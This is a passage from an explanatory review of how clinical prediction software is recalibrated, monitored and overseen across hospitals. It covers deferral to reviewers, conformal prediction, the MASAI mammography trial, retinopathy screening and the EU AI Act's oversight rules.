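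Recalibration didn't help the model rank patients, and it can't, because a correction with a positive slope keeps their scores in the same order. It also can't repair errors that cancel out. If a model's predictions are too high for men and too low for women by the same amount, an analyst who pools both sexes may find nothing to correct.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on how many patients have the outcome. For uncommon outcomes, the standard error of the intercept is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of outcomes. About 100 outcomes give a standard error of 0.1, so an estimated risk of 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 12%. Observing 100 outcomes takes about 1,000 patients if the risk is 10%, and 5,000 if it is 2%.

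Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score*, used a 2015 survey of American school students to build a score that identifies those who had attempted suicide in the past year, then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four. Updating the intercept with data from 1,000 new students, about 100 of whom had made an attempt, gave close calibration in 76% to 88% of repeated runs. Using 2,000 students raised this to between 92% and 100%. The surveys covered one country over eight years, so moving a score between countries could easily require a bigger correction.

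### Retraining on local data

When the relationships between inputs and the outcome differ across sites, shifting the predictions is not enough. A hospital can re-estimate the whole model from its own patients' data, but then it has to estimate many numbers instead of one or two.

Ma and colleagues compared refitting the model with updating its intercept. With 250 new students, refitting lowered the model's AUC by about 0.04, and updating the intercept did better in all 50 repetitions. A sample of that size includes only about 25 students who have attempted suicide, far too few to re-estimate the effects of 14 predictors reliably. A small clinic could therefore make a purchased model worse by refitting it to its own patients.

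Retraining on a fixed schedule may also be unnecessary. Ma and colleagues describe earlier studies of suicide prediction in American health records. One study of 77,973 patients found early miscalibration, which recalibration corrected. Another, covering about 13.1 million later visits, found that the original model stayed accurate and that rebuilding it every year brought no consistent benefit. It seems better to update a model only when a check finds a problem.

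Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, give a useful way to think about the choice. They used nine intensive care databases covering 400,000 patients in the United States, Europe and China, and found three regimes:

- With very little local data, a hospital should use the outside model as it is.
- With a moderate amount, it should refit the outside model to its own patients.
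- With plenty, it should train its own model, because the outside data no longer add anything.

The boundaries depend on the hospital and the outcome. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that quadrupling the outside data improves a model about as much as doubling the local data. Local records are therefore worth collecting even where they are scarce, but an intensive care unit with a few hundred patients is unlikely to get a good model from its own data alone.

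### Relying on patterns that should hold everywhere

A developer could instead try to build a model that needs less local adjustment, by using only relationships that should hold at every site. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, whose effect of raising blood pressure should be much the same in Boston and Amsterdam. Patients who receive vasopressors are more likely to die, because doctors give them to the very ill, but the strength of that association depends on how readily local doctors prescribe them.

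Their method, *anchor regression*, penalises a model for being wrong on average at any one training hospital, even if its errors cancel out across all of them. It chooses the model that minimises the following quantity, added up over the training hospitals:

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)²

Here n is the number of patients at that hospital, and γ (gamma) is a number of at least 1 that the developer chooses. There is no penalty when γ is 1.

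Suppose (with invented figures) that a developer has two candidate models and two equally large training hospitals. Model A has an average squared error of 0.10, but its predictions average 10 percentage points too high at one hospital and 10 too low at the other. Model B has an average squared error of 0.11, but its predictions are right on average at both hospitals. With ordinary training, the developer would choose A because its average squared error is lower. The penalty adds (γ − 1) × 0.01 per patient to A's score and nothing to B's, so B has the lower score when γ is above 2.

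B performs worse than A at both training hospitals, but its performance is more stable. At a new hospital where A's predictions are off by 20 points on average, A's squared error would rise to 0.13, while B's would stay at 0.11 if it is as stable there. By choosing B, the developer accepts slightly more error at familiar hospitals to reduce the risk of a large error at unfamiliar ones.

Londschien and colleagues report that the method improved predictions at hospitals outside the training data, especially at those least like the training hospitals. This is encouraging because similar methods have often failed to beat simple baselines in other large comparisons. Lasko and colleagues are more pessimistic about discarding all unstable patterns, because almost everything in a medical record depends partly on local practice, and removing all of it could have a "disastrous effect" on accuracy.

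They would rather split the model in two. One part, retrained at each site, infers the patient's condition from the local records. The other predicts what that condition will lead to, which should be the same everywhere. De Fauw and colleagues built a model for eye scans this way. Its first part mapped the tissue layers in the scan, and its second classified whether the patient needed a specialist. On a new type of scanner, the model made the wrong referral decision for 46% of patients. Retraining only the first part cut this to 3%.

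This is the most impressive repair among these examples, but the case was unusually favourable. The researchers knew that the scanner was the problem, and experts could label the tissue on a scan. The "true condition" behind a typical hospital record is harder to label, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full version of their proposal for such records.

### Monitoring after the software goes live

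A model that passes its local test may fail later if the hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease arrives, so somebody has to keep comparing its predictions with outcomes. Two problems make this difficult.

Outcomes can take years to appear. If a model predicts the five-year risk of stroke, a hospital that starts using it today can't fully check its predictions for five years. The hospital can compare strokes in the first year with the number the model implies for that year, but it will have far fewer strokes to count. Recording delays can also bias early counts. If staff record a clot on the day it happens but wait 90 days to record that a patient has had no clot, the early records will contain mostly clots and the risk will look much higher than it is.

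A hospital can monitor a model's inputs and predictions without waiting for outcomes. The kidney model's failure would have been obvious on the first day, because it flagged everyone. But changes in the inputs don't reliably show whether the predictions have become worse. In three of Ma and colleagues' four later surveys, changes in the students' characteristics and changes in how those characteristics related to suicide attempts pushed the average risk in opposite directions. Anyone monitoring only the characteristics would have got the direction of the problem wrong whenever the change in the relationship had the larger effect.

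The other difficulty is that a useful prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 20% risk of deteriorating. The hospital gives extra care to anyone above 15%, and this care halves the risk. Ten patients deteriorate instead of 20, so the model appears to predict twice the true risk. If an analyst recalibrates it to match these results, similar patients will get a prediction of 10% and no extra care, and 20 in every 100 will deteriorate. The model will then underestimate the risk, and the next recalibration will raise its predictions again.

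The pneumonia model had the same problem from the start, because intensive care had already lowered the death rate among patients with asthma. To avoid this problem, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the extra care. This means estimating a treatment effect, which requires assumptions like those needed to apply an effect estimated in one population to another.

Randomisation needs fewer assumptions. The hospital could hide the alert for a randomly chosen share of patients and record their outcomes under ordinary care. About 250 patients would be enough to estimate a 20% risk to within 5 percentage points. Hiding the alert is hard to justify once it is known to save lives, but much easier when a hospital is first introducing it and could let some wards start later than others.

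El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews of what should happen after a clinical AI system is built. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but found little evidence from systems in routine use. They also showed little agreement on which measures to watch, how bad a result should be before someone acts, or what that action should be.

The evidence on eye-screening software has a similar gap. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the published evidence for each product available in Europe, Australia and America. Of 15 products in its table, nine had been validated in more than one country, but only two had evidence from after they went on the market.

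### Which hospitals can test locally

Most American hospitals that use predictive software say they test it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used such software in 2024. Among the users:

| Tested on local data for | At least some models | All or most models |
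|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after going live | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably make hospitals' testing look better than it is. About half of the hospitals didn't respond, and the survey didn't ask how thorough the tests were. Few of the users said they tested nothing, but 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

The ability to test is also uneven, even in one of the richest countries in the world. Among hospitals there that used prediction models, 76% of those belonging to a group had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. An African health post with one clinical worker can't run a silent trial, and if it sees few patients, it wouldn't learn much from one.

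The amount of testing work is also growing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found from a 2025 survey that hospitals using AI used it for about nine different purposes on average. A hospital would need a permanent team to test each use properly.

### Pooling results across sites

Clinics too small to test a prediction model alone can test it together without sharing patients' records. For each range of predicted risk, a clinic could send a central monitor the number of patients it had, the number of outcomes the software predicted and the number that occurred.

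Such a monitor could even detect a wrong choice of effect measure. Suppose the software assumes a constant risk ratio for the thrombosis drug, so that it predicts a 10% risk where the survival ratio gives 6%. If the survival ratio is right and the clinics pool 6,100 patients who took the drug, the counts would look like this:

| Risk predicted by the software | Patients | Clots predicted | Clots expected to occur |
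|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 21 |

The shortfalls in the last two rows are each about four standard deviations, far too large to blame on chance.

The pattern also helps to locate the fault. If the software has the wrong baseline risk for one country, its predictions will be off only in that country. If it has the wrong rule, its predictions will be too high for high-risk patients in every country but about right for low-risk patients.

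Recalibration could then correct most of the error. With an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.73, the three predictions become 2.0%, 6.6% and 20.8%, close to the true 2.0%, 6.0% and 20.8%. A developer could therefore correct the predictions before settling the argument about effect measures. But a similar shortfall would also appear if doctors avoided giving the drug to the patients they thought most likely to clot, or watched those patients more closely, as they may do. The pattern therefore gives an analyst reason to re-examine the rule but doesn't prove that the rule is wrong.

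Pooling everything into one total would be a mistake. If the true risk is 14% at half of the clinics and 6% at the other half, a prediction of 10% will look perfect overall and be wrong everywhere. Looking at each clinic separately brings back the problem of small numbers. Statisticians compromise by giving each clinic a weighted average of its own correction and the network's:

weight on the clinic's own data = τ² / (τ² + s²)

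Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the clinics' true corrections, and s is the standard error of this clinic's own estimate. If τ is 0.3 on the log odds scale and the risk is about 10%, a clinic's own estimate gets a weight of 17% with 25 patients and 76% with 390. A small clinic's correction therefore comes mostly from the other clinics' data, and its own data count for more as its patients accumulate. This works badly for a clinic that is unlike the rest of the network, which is a good reason to group similar clinics together.

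Someone has to do the monitoring. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of the American hospitals that used predictive software in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Such a company may be well placed to collect the counts, but it would be evaluating its own models, so an independent body should be able to see the counts too.

A central monitor would also raise false alarms. If it checked each of the hypothetical product's 500,000 combinations of treatment, outcome and population at the usual 5% significance level, it would raise about 25,000 in every round, too many for any team to investigate. Setting the level at 1 in 100,000 would reduce this to about five. Detection would be slower, because distinguishing a true risk of 6% from a predicted 10% would then take about 1,450 patients instead of 390. A large network could collect that many within a year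 for common drugs, and its analysts could spend their time finding out why the predictions had failed.

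## Sending only selected cases to a person

A central monitor can show that a model's predictions are wrong, but only after the outcomes of many patients are known. To protect a patient today, somebody has to review that patient's case, and most health systems don't have enough clinicians to review every case properly. *Deferral* rations their time. The software scores each case by how likely its own answer is to be wrong, decides the cases with low scores and sends the rest to a person.

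### What 500 reviews can catch

Suppose a network of clinics runs 10,000 cases a day through its software, which gets 200 of them wrong. Its clinicians can review 500 cases a day, and they catch 70% of the errors they see. If they pick cases at random, they will see 5% of the errors, or 10, and catch 7. If they instead review the 500 cases with the highest scores, and those contain 60% of the errors, they will see 120 and catch 84.

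Reviewers also change some answers that were right. If they wrongly change 10% of the correct answers they see, random review creates 49 new errors and catches 7, so patients would be better off without it. Reviewing the flagged cases creates 38 new errors and catches 84.

The benefit depends on the score, which may stop tracking errors at a new site:

| Situation | Errors a day | Share of errors in the 500 reviewed | Caught | Missed |
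|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 200 | 5% | 7 | 193 |
| Score works well | 200 | 60% | 84 | 116 |
| New site, score half as good | 200 | 30% | 42 | 158 |
| New site, score useless, twice the errors | 400 | 5% | 14 | 386 |
| New site, errors mostly get low scores | 400 | 2% | 6 | 394 |

Reviewers would still get 500 cases a day, so the problem wouldn't show up in their workload. Their corrections would fall from 84 a day to 14 or fewer, and a manager could easily take the drop as a sign that the software had improved.

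A network can guard against this by spending some reviews on cases the software didn't flag. Suppose that each day reviewers take the 400 cases with the highest scores, which contain 55% of the errors, and 100 of the other cases at random. They will catch about 78 errors a day instead of 84. In return, they learn how often the unflagged cases are wrong. At the original site, they would find about 7 errors in ten days of random checks. If the score became useless, they would find about 14, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the score still worked.

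So far, staffing has set the threshold for review. A network could also set it by comparing the harm of an uncaught error with the cost of a review. Suppose that harm equals the cost of 100 reviews, and reviews prevent 70% of errors on average. If the software's answer has a probability e of being wrong, a review is worthwhile when 0.7 × e × 100 is more than 1, or when e is above about 1.4%. If 2,000 cases a day pass that threshold and clinicians can review only 500, the network is short of reviewers, which a threshold chosen to produce exactly 500 cases would hide.

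### Sending cases to whoever does better

A case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for a person. Suppose (with invented figures) that software reads blurred chest X-rays correctly 60% of the time and a radiologist 62%. For a certain kind of shadow in clear images, the software is right 85% of the time and the radiologist 97%, because the patient's records explain the shadow. If the software refers its least certain cases, it will send the blurred images, and the radiologist will correct a net 2 in every 100. Referring the shadow cases instead would correct a net 12.

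*Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021) describes two ways to train a system to send selected cases to a person. *Learning with rejection* trains a model to make the diagnosis and to recognise cases it should not decide. *Learning to defer* trains the model to aim for the best overall accuracy of the model and the human together. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier to predict the answer and a *rejector* to choose between the classifier and the expert. The training data must include examples of the expert's decisions.

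*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) allows for an expert who has information the software lacks, such as the medical records in the X-ray example. That extra information is probably the best reason to involve a person. But the rejector doesn't receive the records, so it can only learn which kinds of X-ray tend to need them.

The method also creates a problem for software used worldwide, because reviewers as well as patients differ between sites. If a clinic has no radiologist and its nurse reads the shadows correctly 80% of the time, a rejector trained on radiologists will keep sending those cases to the nurse and make the clinic's results worse. To avoid this, the developer needs records of decisions by the people who will do the reviewing. Without those records, developers can give every deferral the same penalty, but then the system can't learn which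 cases a person handles better.

Sending the thrombosis patient's case to a clinician would not help the patient much, because the clinician can't tell whether 10% or 6% is right. It makes more sense to have an analyst choose the effect measure once than to send every such case to a clinician.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A score can be badly wrong about the software's own reliability, so developers want a threshold that comes with a guarantee. *Conformal prediction* offers one. Instead of a single answer, the software gives a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. For a target of 90%, the usual version works like this:

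1. Take 99 reference patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data did not train the model.
2. For each one, subtract the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means the model gave the truth little chance.
3. Put the 99 results in order and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%.

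If the model gives a new patient a 95% chance of being healthy and a 5% chance of disease, the set of plausible answers contains only "healthy". If it gives 60% and 40%, the set contains both answers. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use these sets to triage patients. The software releases a patient without review if the set contains only "healthy" and flags the patient for urgent attention if the set contains only "disease". It sends the case to a person for ordinary review if the set contains both answers or neither.

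The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of new patients' sets will contain the true diagnosis, provided the new patients come from the same population as the reference patients. When a new patient's result is ranked with those of the 99 reference patients, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although its sets will often contain too many answers to be useful.

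Because the 90% target is an average across all patients, software could meet it even if it left a disease that affects 5% of patients out of every sick patient's set. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on images of seven skin conditions. The sets met the target overall, but they contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

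The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases the software decides alone. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no diagnosis with a 90% target. The software could give both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. It would meet the target even though every case it decided without a person was wrong. For deferral, they recommend choosing a confidence threshold with methods that guarantee accuracy for cases above it.

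A developer can protect sick patients by using reference patients who have the disease to set a separate threshold. To guarantee that the sets miss the disease in no more than 1% of sick patients, the method needs at least 99 sick reference patients, and with fewer it can't release anyone. If 2% of patients have the disease, a clinic would have to follow about 5,000 people to find 99.

Li and colleagues found both problems in records of patients with lung cancer. They shifted the predictions to match the local frequency of the outcome, much like updating an intercept, and then set one threshold for everyone. This reduced the number of reviews, but partly by exempting patients who had the outcome. Separate thresholds exempted fewer of these patients, but only because they sent nearly everyone back to a person.

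Small reference samples are risky even when the disease is not rare. The 90% is an average over all the reference samples a hospital might have drawn, but a hospital usually draws one and keeps it. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly drew small samples of tissue images. With 10 images per sample, 19% of the samples produced sets that contained the correct answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images per sample, this shortfall disappeared.

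### When the guarantee travels badly

The assumption that a new patient is equally likely to take any place in the ordering fails at a new site. If the model assigns the true diagnosis a lower probability there, new patients will cluster at the high end of the ordering, and more than 10% of sets will omit the true diagnosis.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumours in slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others. The guarantee failed there, and it also failed when they kept the original clinics and changed only how common tumours were. Using 1,000 images from the new clinics as the reference set restored the guarantee, but somebody had to label those images, and each new setting would need its own labelled set.

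*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. Five models trained on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, predicted who had chronic kidney disease. For test patients from the same data, between 80% and 98% of the models' prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis, but for 97 patients in Boston, only 21% to 25% did. One model gave a single answer for every Boston patient, so a deferral system built on it would have sent none of them to a person, even though about three quarters of its answers were wrong.

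This stress test used a tiny sample, and it was especially harsh because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and the software filled them in with typical Indian values. Real products should do better, but the test shows that a system can lose accuracy without deferring more cases.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, try to repair the guarantee using unlabelled local cases. Their method reduced the loss of coverage on standard datasets of digits and everyday images, but it produced larger prediction sets. In a clinic, larger sets would mean more cases for people to review.

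### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence that a score can direct experts' attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes, although the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

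The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about 7% of the total. So the software never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists could see the score. For higher-scoring mammograms, they read the image unmarked and could then turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the screening itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the follow-up, including *interval cancers*, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

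| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false positives. This result is much stronger than those of most of the experiments on checking machine advice, and it comes from ordinary screening rather than written cases.

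The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers, its main outcome, by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that goal but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding 76 more cancers at screening with AI. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, both those found at screening and interval cancers, that were found at screening. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If both groups had had 93, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%. Finding more cancers at screening helps women whose cancers would have grown, but not those whose cancers would never have harmed them. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI group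 had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers than the other group, which is reassuring.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows why the scoring worked. Of the 244 cancers found with AI, 208 were in the 2,875 mammograms that scored 10, and six were in the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7.

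The trial didn't test leaving those 30,464 unread, which would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings, and the six cancers are only the ones a radiologist found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the figure for cancers found at screening to 93.5% but left the figure for interval cancers almost unchanged. The score is therefore much less reliable for the cancers that radiologists also miss.

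Radiologists also had information that wasn't in the image. Among women whose mammograms scored 1 to 9, about a quarter of the recalls were due to symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

### Would it work in other screening programmes?

The 44% saving depends on a country's existing screening. Where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the Swedish system would add a second reading for about 7% of them. It might still find more cancers, but the trial didn't compare it with single reading. A country without a screening programme has no readings to save, and would first need mammography machines, radiologists and treatment for the women they recall.

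The trial's results also depend on who read the mammograms. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Less experienced readers might recall many more, especially if they are prone to automation bias. The trial also used one brand of mammography machine and one AI product, in a programme that recalls unusually few women.

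Other studies suggest that results vary with the software and how a programme uses it. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which AI-supported double reading raised detection from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women but did not reduce the number of readings. In Swedish and Hungarian studies that used AI differently, detection rose by only 4% to 5%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design that guards against automation bias. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sends the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist was worried.

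A country could repeat the trial's approach on a smaller scale. It could start by scoring past mammograms with known outcomes and calculating the share of cancers, including interval cancers, that score 10. If that share is well below Norway's, single reading of lower-scoring mammograms would be hard to justify.

### Eye screening without a specialist

In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every image, but software can screen for *diabetic retinopathy*, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a specialist reading the photographs. A health worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient. This is attractive in places with few eye doctors. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a meta-analysis of real-world use in which software detected 95.3% of cases serious enough to refer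 and correctly cleared 92.1% of other patients.

Removing the human reader can help patients by giving them their results sooner. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS, in which software screened 827 people with diabetes and referred 275 of them. Some got the result immediately, and the others got their referral advice later, after a human had graded the images. Of those who got the result immediately, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the trial measured attendance, not eyesight.

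Software used without a specialist has to recognise photographs it can't read. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that, of 686 eyes photographed at a community health centre in Moga, India, human graders found 50 ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The software recognised only four of the 50 (8%), none of which had a cataract. Patients with cataracts need an eye specialist anyway, so the software failed to defer in some of the cases where it matters most. It also missed about a fifth of the eyes with retinopathy serious enough to refer, and about three quarters of the eyes with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision.

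Many accuracy figures leave out ungradable images. The review of follow-up appointments mentions 31 studies in low- and middle-income countries that did so. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* tested software in Liberia that works without an internet connection. The study also assessed accuracy only in gradable cases, and few patients there had disease serious enough to refer.

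Leaving patients with unreadable images out of the results can make a programme look much better than it is. Suppose software detects disease in 95% of affected patients with readable images, but 12% of affected patients have unreadable ones. If the clinic sends that 12% home, it will find only 84% of affected patients. Patients with unreadable images may also differ from other patients. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, they were older than those whose screening succeeded, with an average age of 72. At their next screening, 28% still had unreadable images and 10% had retinopathy.

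The safe policy is to refer everyone whose images the software can't read, but the eye clinic then has to see them. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* reports on 587 people screened in Dominica. Human graders found that 267 had disease serious enough to refer, and another 52 had ungradable images of both eyes. That makes at least 319 referrals, or 54% of those screened. A specialist who could see 20 new patients a week would need about 16 weeks to see them all.

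When eye specialists are scarce, a programme also has to choose a threshold for which patients they see first. In Dominica, 111 people had disease that threatened their sight, and another 52 had ungradable images. Seeing these two groups would take about eight weeks, and the other patients could be seen after that. This only works if the software can tell severe disease from moderate disease, so a programme has to test the software for that as well as for whether it refers the right people.

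### Letting software act within limits

Some decisions are too frequent for any case-by-case review. An automated insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for one patient. A clinician can't approve each one, but can set limits in advance and let the software act freely within those limits, an arrangement called *bounded autonomy*.

Suppose a clinician allows a pump to give between 0 and 2 units of insulin an hour (the figures are invented). A faulty sensor reports high blood sugar when the true level is normal, and the software calculates a dose of 4 units an hour. The limit holds the pump to 2, but if the patient needs only 1, they will have received 6 units too many after six hours, which could be dangerous. The clinician therefore also needs to limit the total over several hours, and the system needs a way to detect a faulty sensor.

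Limits can also do harm. During an infection, the patient may need 3 units of insulin an hour, and a pump limited to 2 will let blood sugar rise. The software should alert someone when it stays at a limit, so a system with bounded autonomy must still defer some cases to a person.

Insulin suits this approach because its effect on blood sugar shows within hours, and the next dose can often correct a small error. A drug that might cause a clot gives no such feedback. Limiting its dose could reduce the danger, but the clinician setting the limit would need to know how the risk depends on the dose, which again raises the problem of applying a trial's results to a new patient.

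Setting limits is probably a better use of a clinician's time than approving outputs. The clinician has only a few decisions to make and time to think about them, and can use facts about the patient that the software may not have, such as whether meals are regular or anyone at home can respond to an alarm. A developer who ships the same default limits to every country can lose this advantage, because busy clinicians may leave them unchanged.

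The number of alarms also has to be limited. If 1% of each pump's decisions hit a limit and raise an alarm, a clinic with 1,000 patients will get 2,880 alarms a day. The clinic would have far fewer to handle if alarms went first to the patient or family, and if the clinician were asked to revisit the limits for any patient whose pump repeatedly reaches them.

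## What regulators ask of the human reviewer, and who answers for errors

A clinician who sets an insulin pump's limits or approves a risk prediction may be held responsible if the patient is harmed. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

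Human review protects patients only if the software works reasonably well where they live and the reviewers can catch its mistakes. A regulator could demand evidence of both. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2026), argues that health institutions should assess not just the model but also whether their own staff are using it safely for the task at hand.

### The European AI Act

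The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets strict duties for *high-risk* systems. In their paper *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk. Some duties fall on the *provider*, usually the developer, and others on the *deployer*, such as a hospital.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The developer must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

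Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each output, so it demands less than human-in-the-loop supervision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border work is exempt. Article 14 has no such rule for a diagnosis or a prescription.

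It also doesn't say how many errors the overseers should catch. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even trained physicians. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between developers and deployers. A developer can warn of it in the manual, but the hospital's staff have to resist it while they are busy.

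A hospital could test its reviewers by giving each one 100 old cases, 20 of them with planted errors. At two minutes a case, this would take a little over three hours. A reviewer who caught 14 of the errors would have a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. That is too imprecise to rank two good reviewers, but the hospital could still identify a reviewer who caught only four. The test would work for errors that are visible in a single case, such as a misread scan, but not for the choice between a 10% and a 6% risk of thrombosis.

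Article 10 comes closer to requiring evidence that a tool works in the target population. The data used to train and test a system must be "sufficiently representative" of the people it is meant for, and must take account of the geographical setting as far as the system's intended purpose requires. A developer who trained a model only on Norwegians and sold it in Romania would have to justify that choice.

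But Article 10 allows developers to meet the standard with a combination of datasets, and it doesn't mention a test at each site. Suppose 95% of the test patients are Norwegian and 5% are Romanian, and the model is right for 90% of the Norwegians and 60% of the Romanians. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, and anyone who sees only that figure would miss the lower accuracy for Romanian patients.

The rule for applying a trial result to new patients gets even less attention. Article 10 requires developers to have suitable practices for formulating assumptions, "in particular" about what their data measure and represent. A strict regulator could read this as covering the choice between a risk ratio and a survival ratio, but the text doesn't mention effect measures. If a system involves no training, Article 10 applies only to its test data. This would be true of software that only multiplied each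 patient's baseline risk by a published ratio, if it counted as AI at all.

Medical devices must also meet separate European device rules. Dennstädt and colleagues say these rules cover clinical safety and performance, so some of the evidence the AI Act does not require may come from meeting them.

### What a hospital must do

Under *Article 26*, a hospital, as the deployer, must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The commentary that Duke Health summarised has a similar list but also includes time. According to an IAPP article about deployers in general, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for reviewing the output, but not whether that person has ever caught an error.

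The hospital must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. Dennstädt and colleagues report that breaking the rules on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

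The duty to stop using a dangerous system depends on somebody noticing the danger. A clinic that sees 25 relevant patients a year could follow every instruction and still have no reason to suspect that a 10% prediction should be 6%. The compliance guide by Dennstädt and colleagues includes technical validation at each site, which is good advice but goes beyond the wording of Articles 10 and 26.

The record-keeping rules have a similar weakness. A hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which must be at least six months. Six months of logs would be almost useless for a model that predicts the five-year risk of stroke. The hospital should keep those logs for more than five years so that it can compare the predictions with what happened.

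Hospitals have some time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, as the law firm CMS confirms. For systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as emergency triage, they apply from 2 December 2027.

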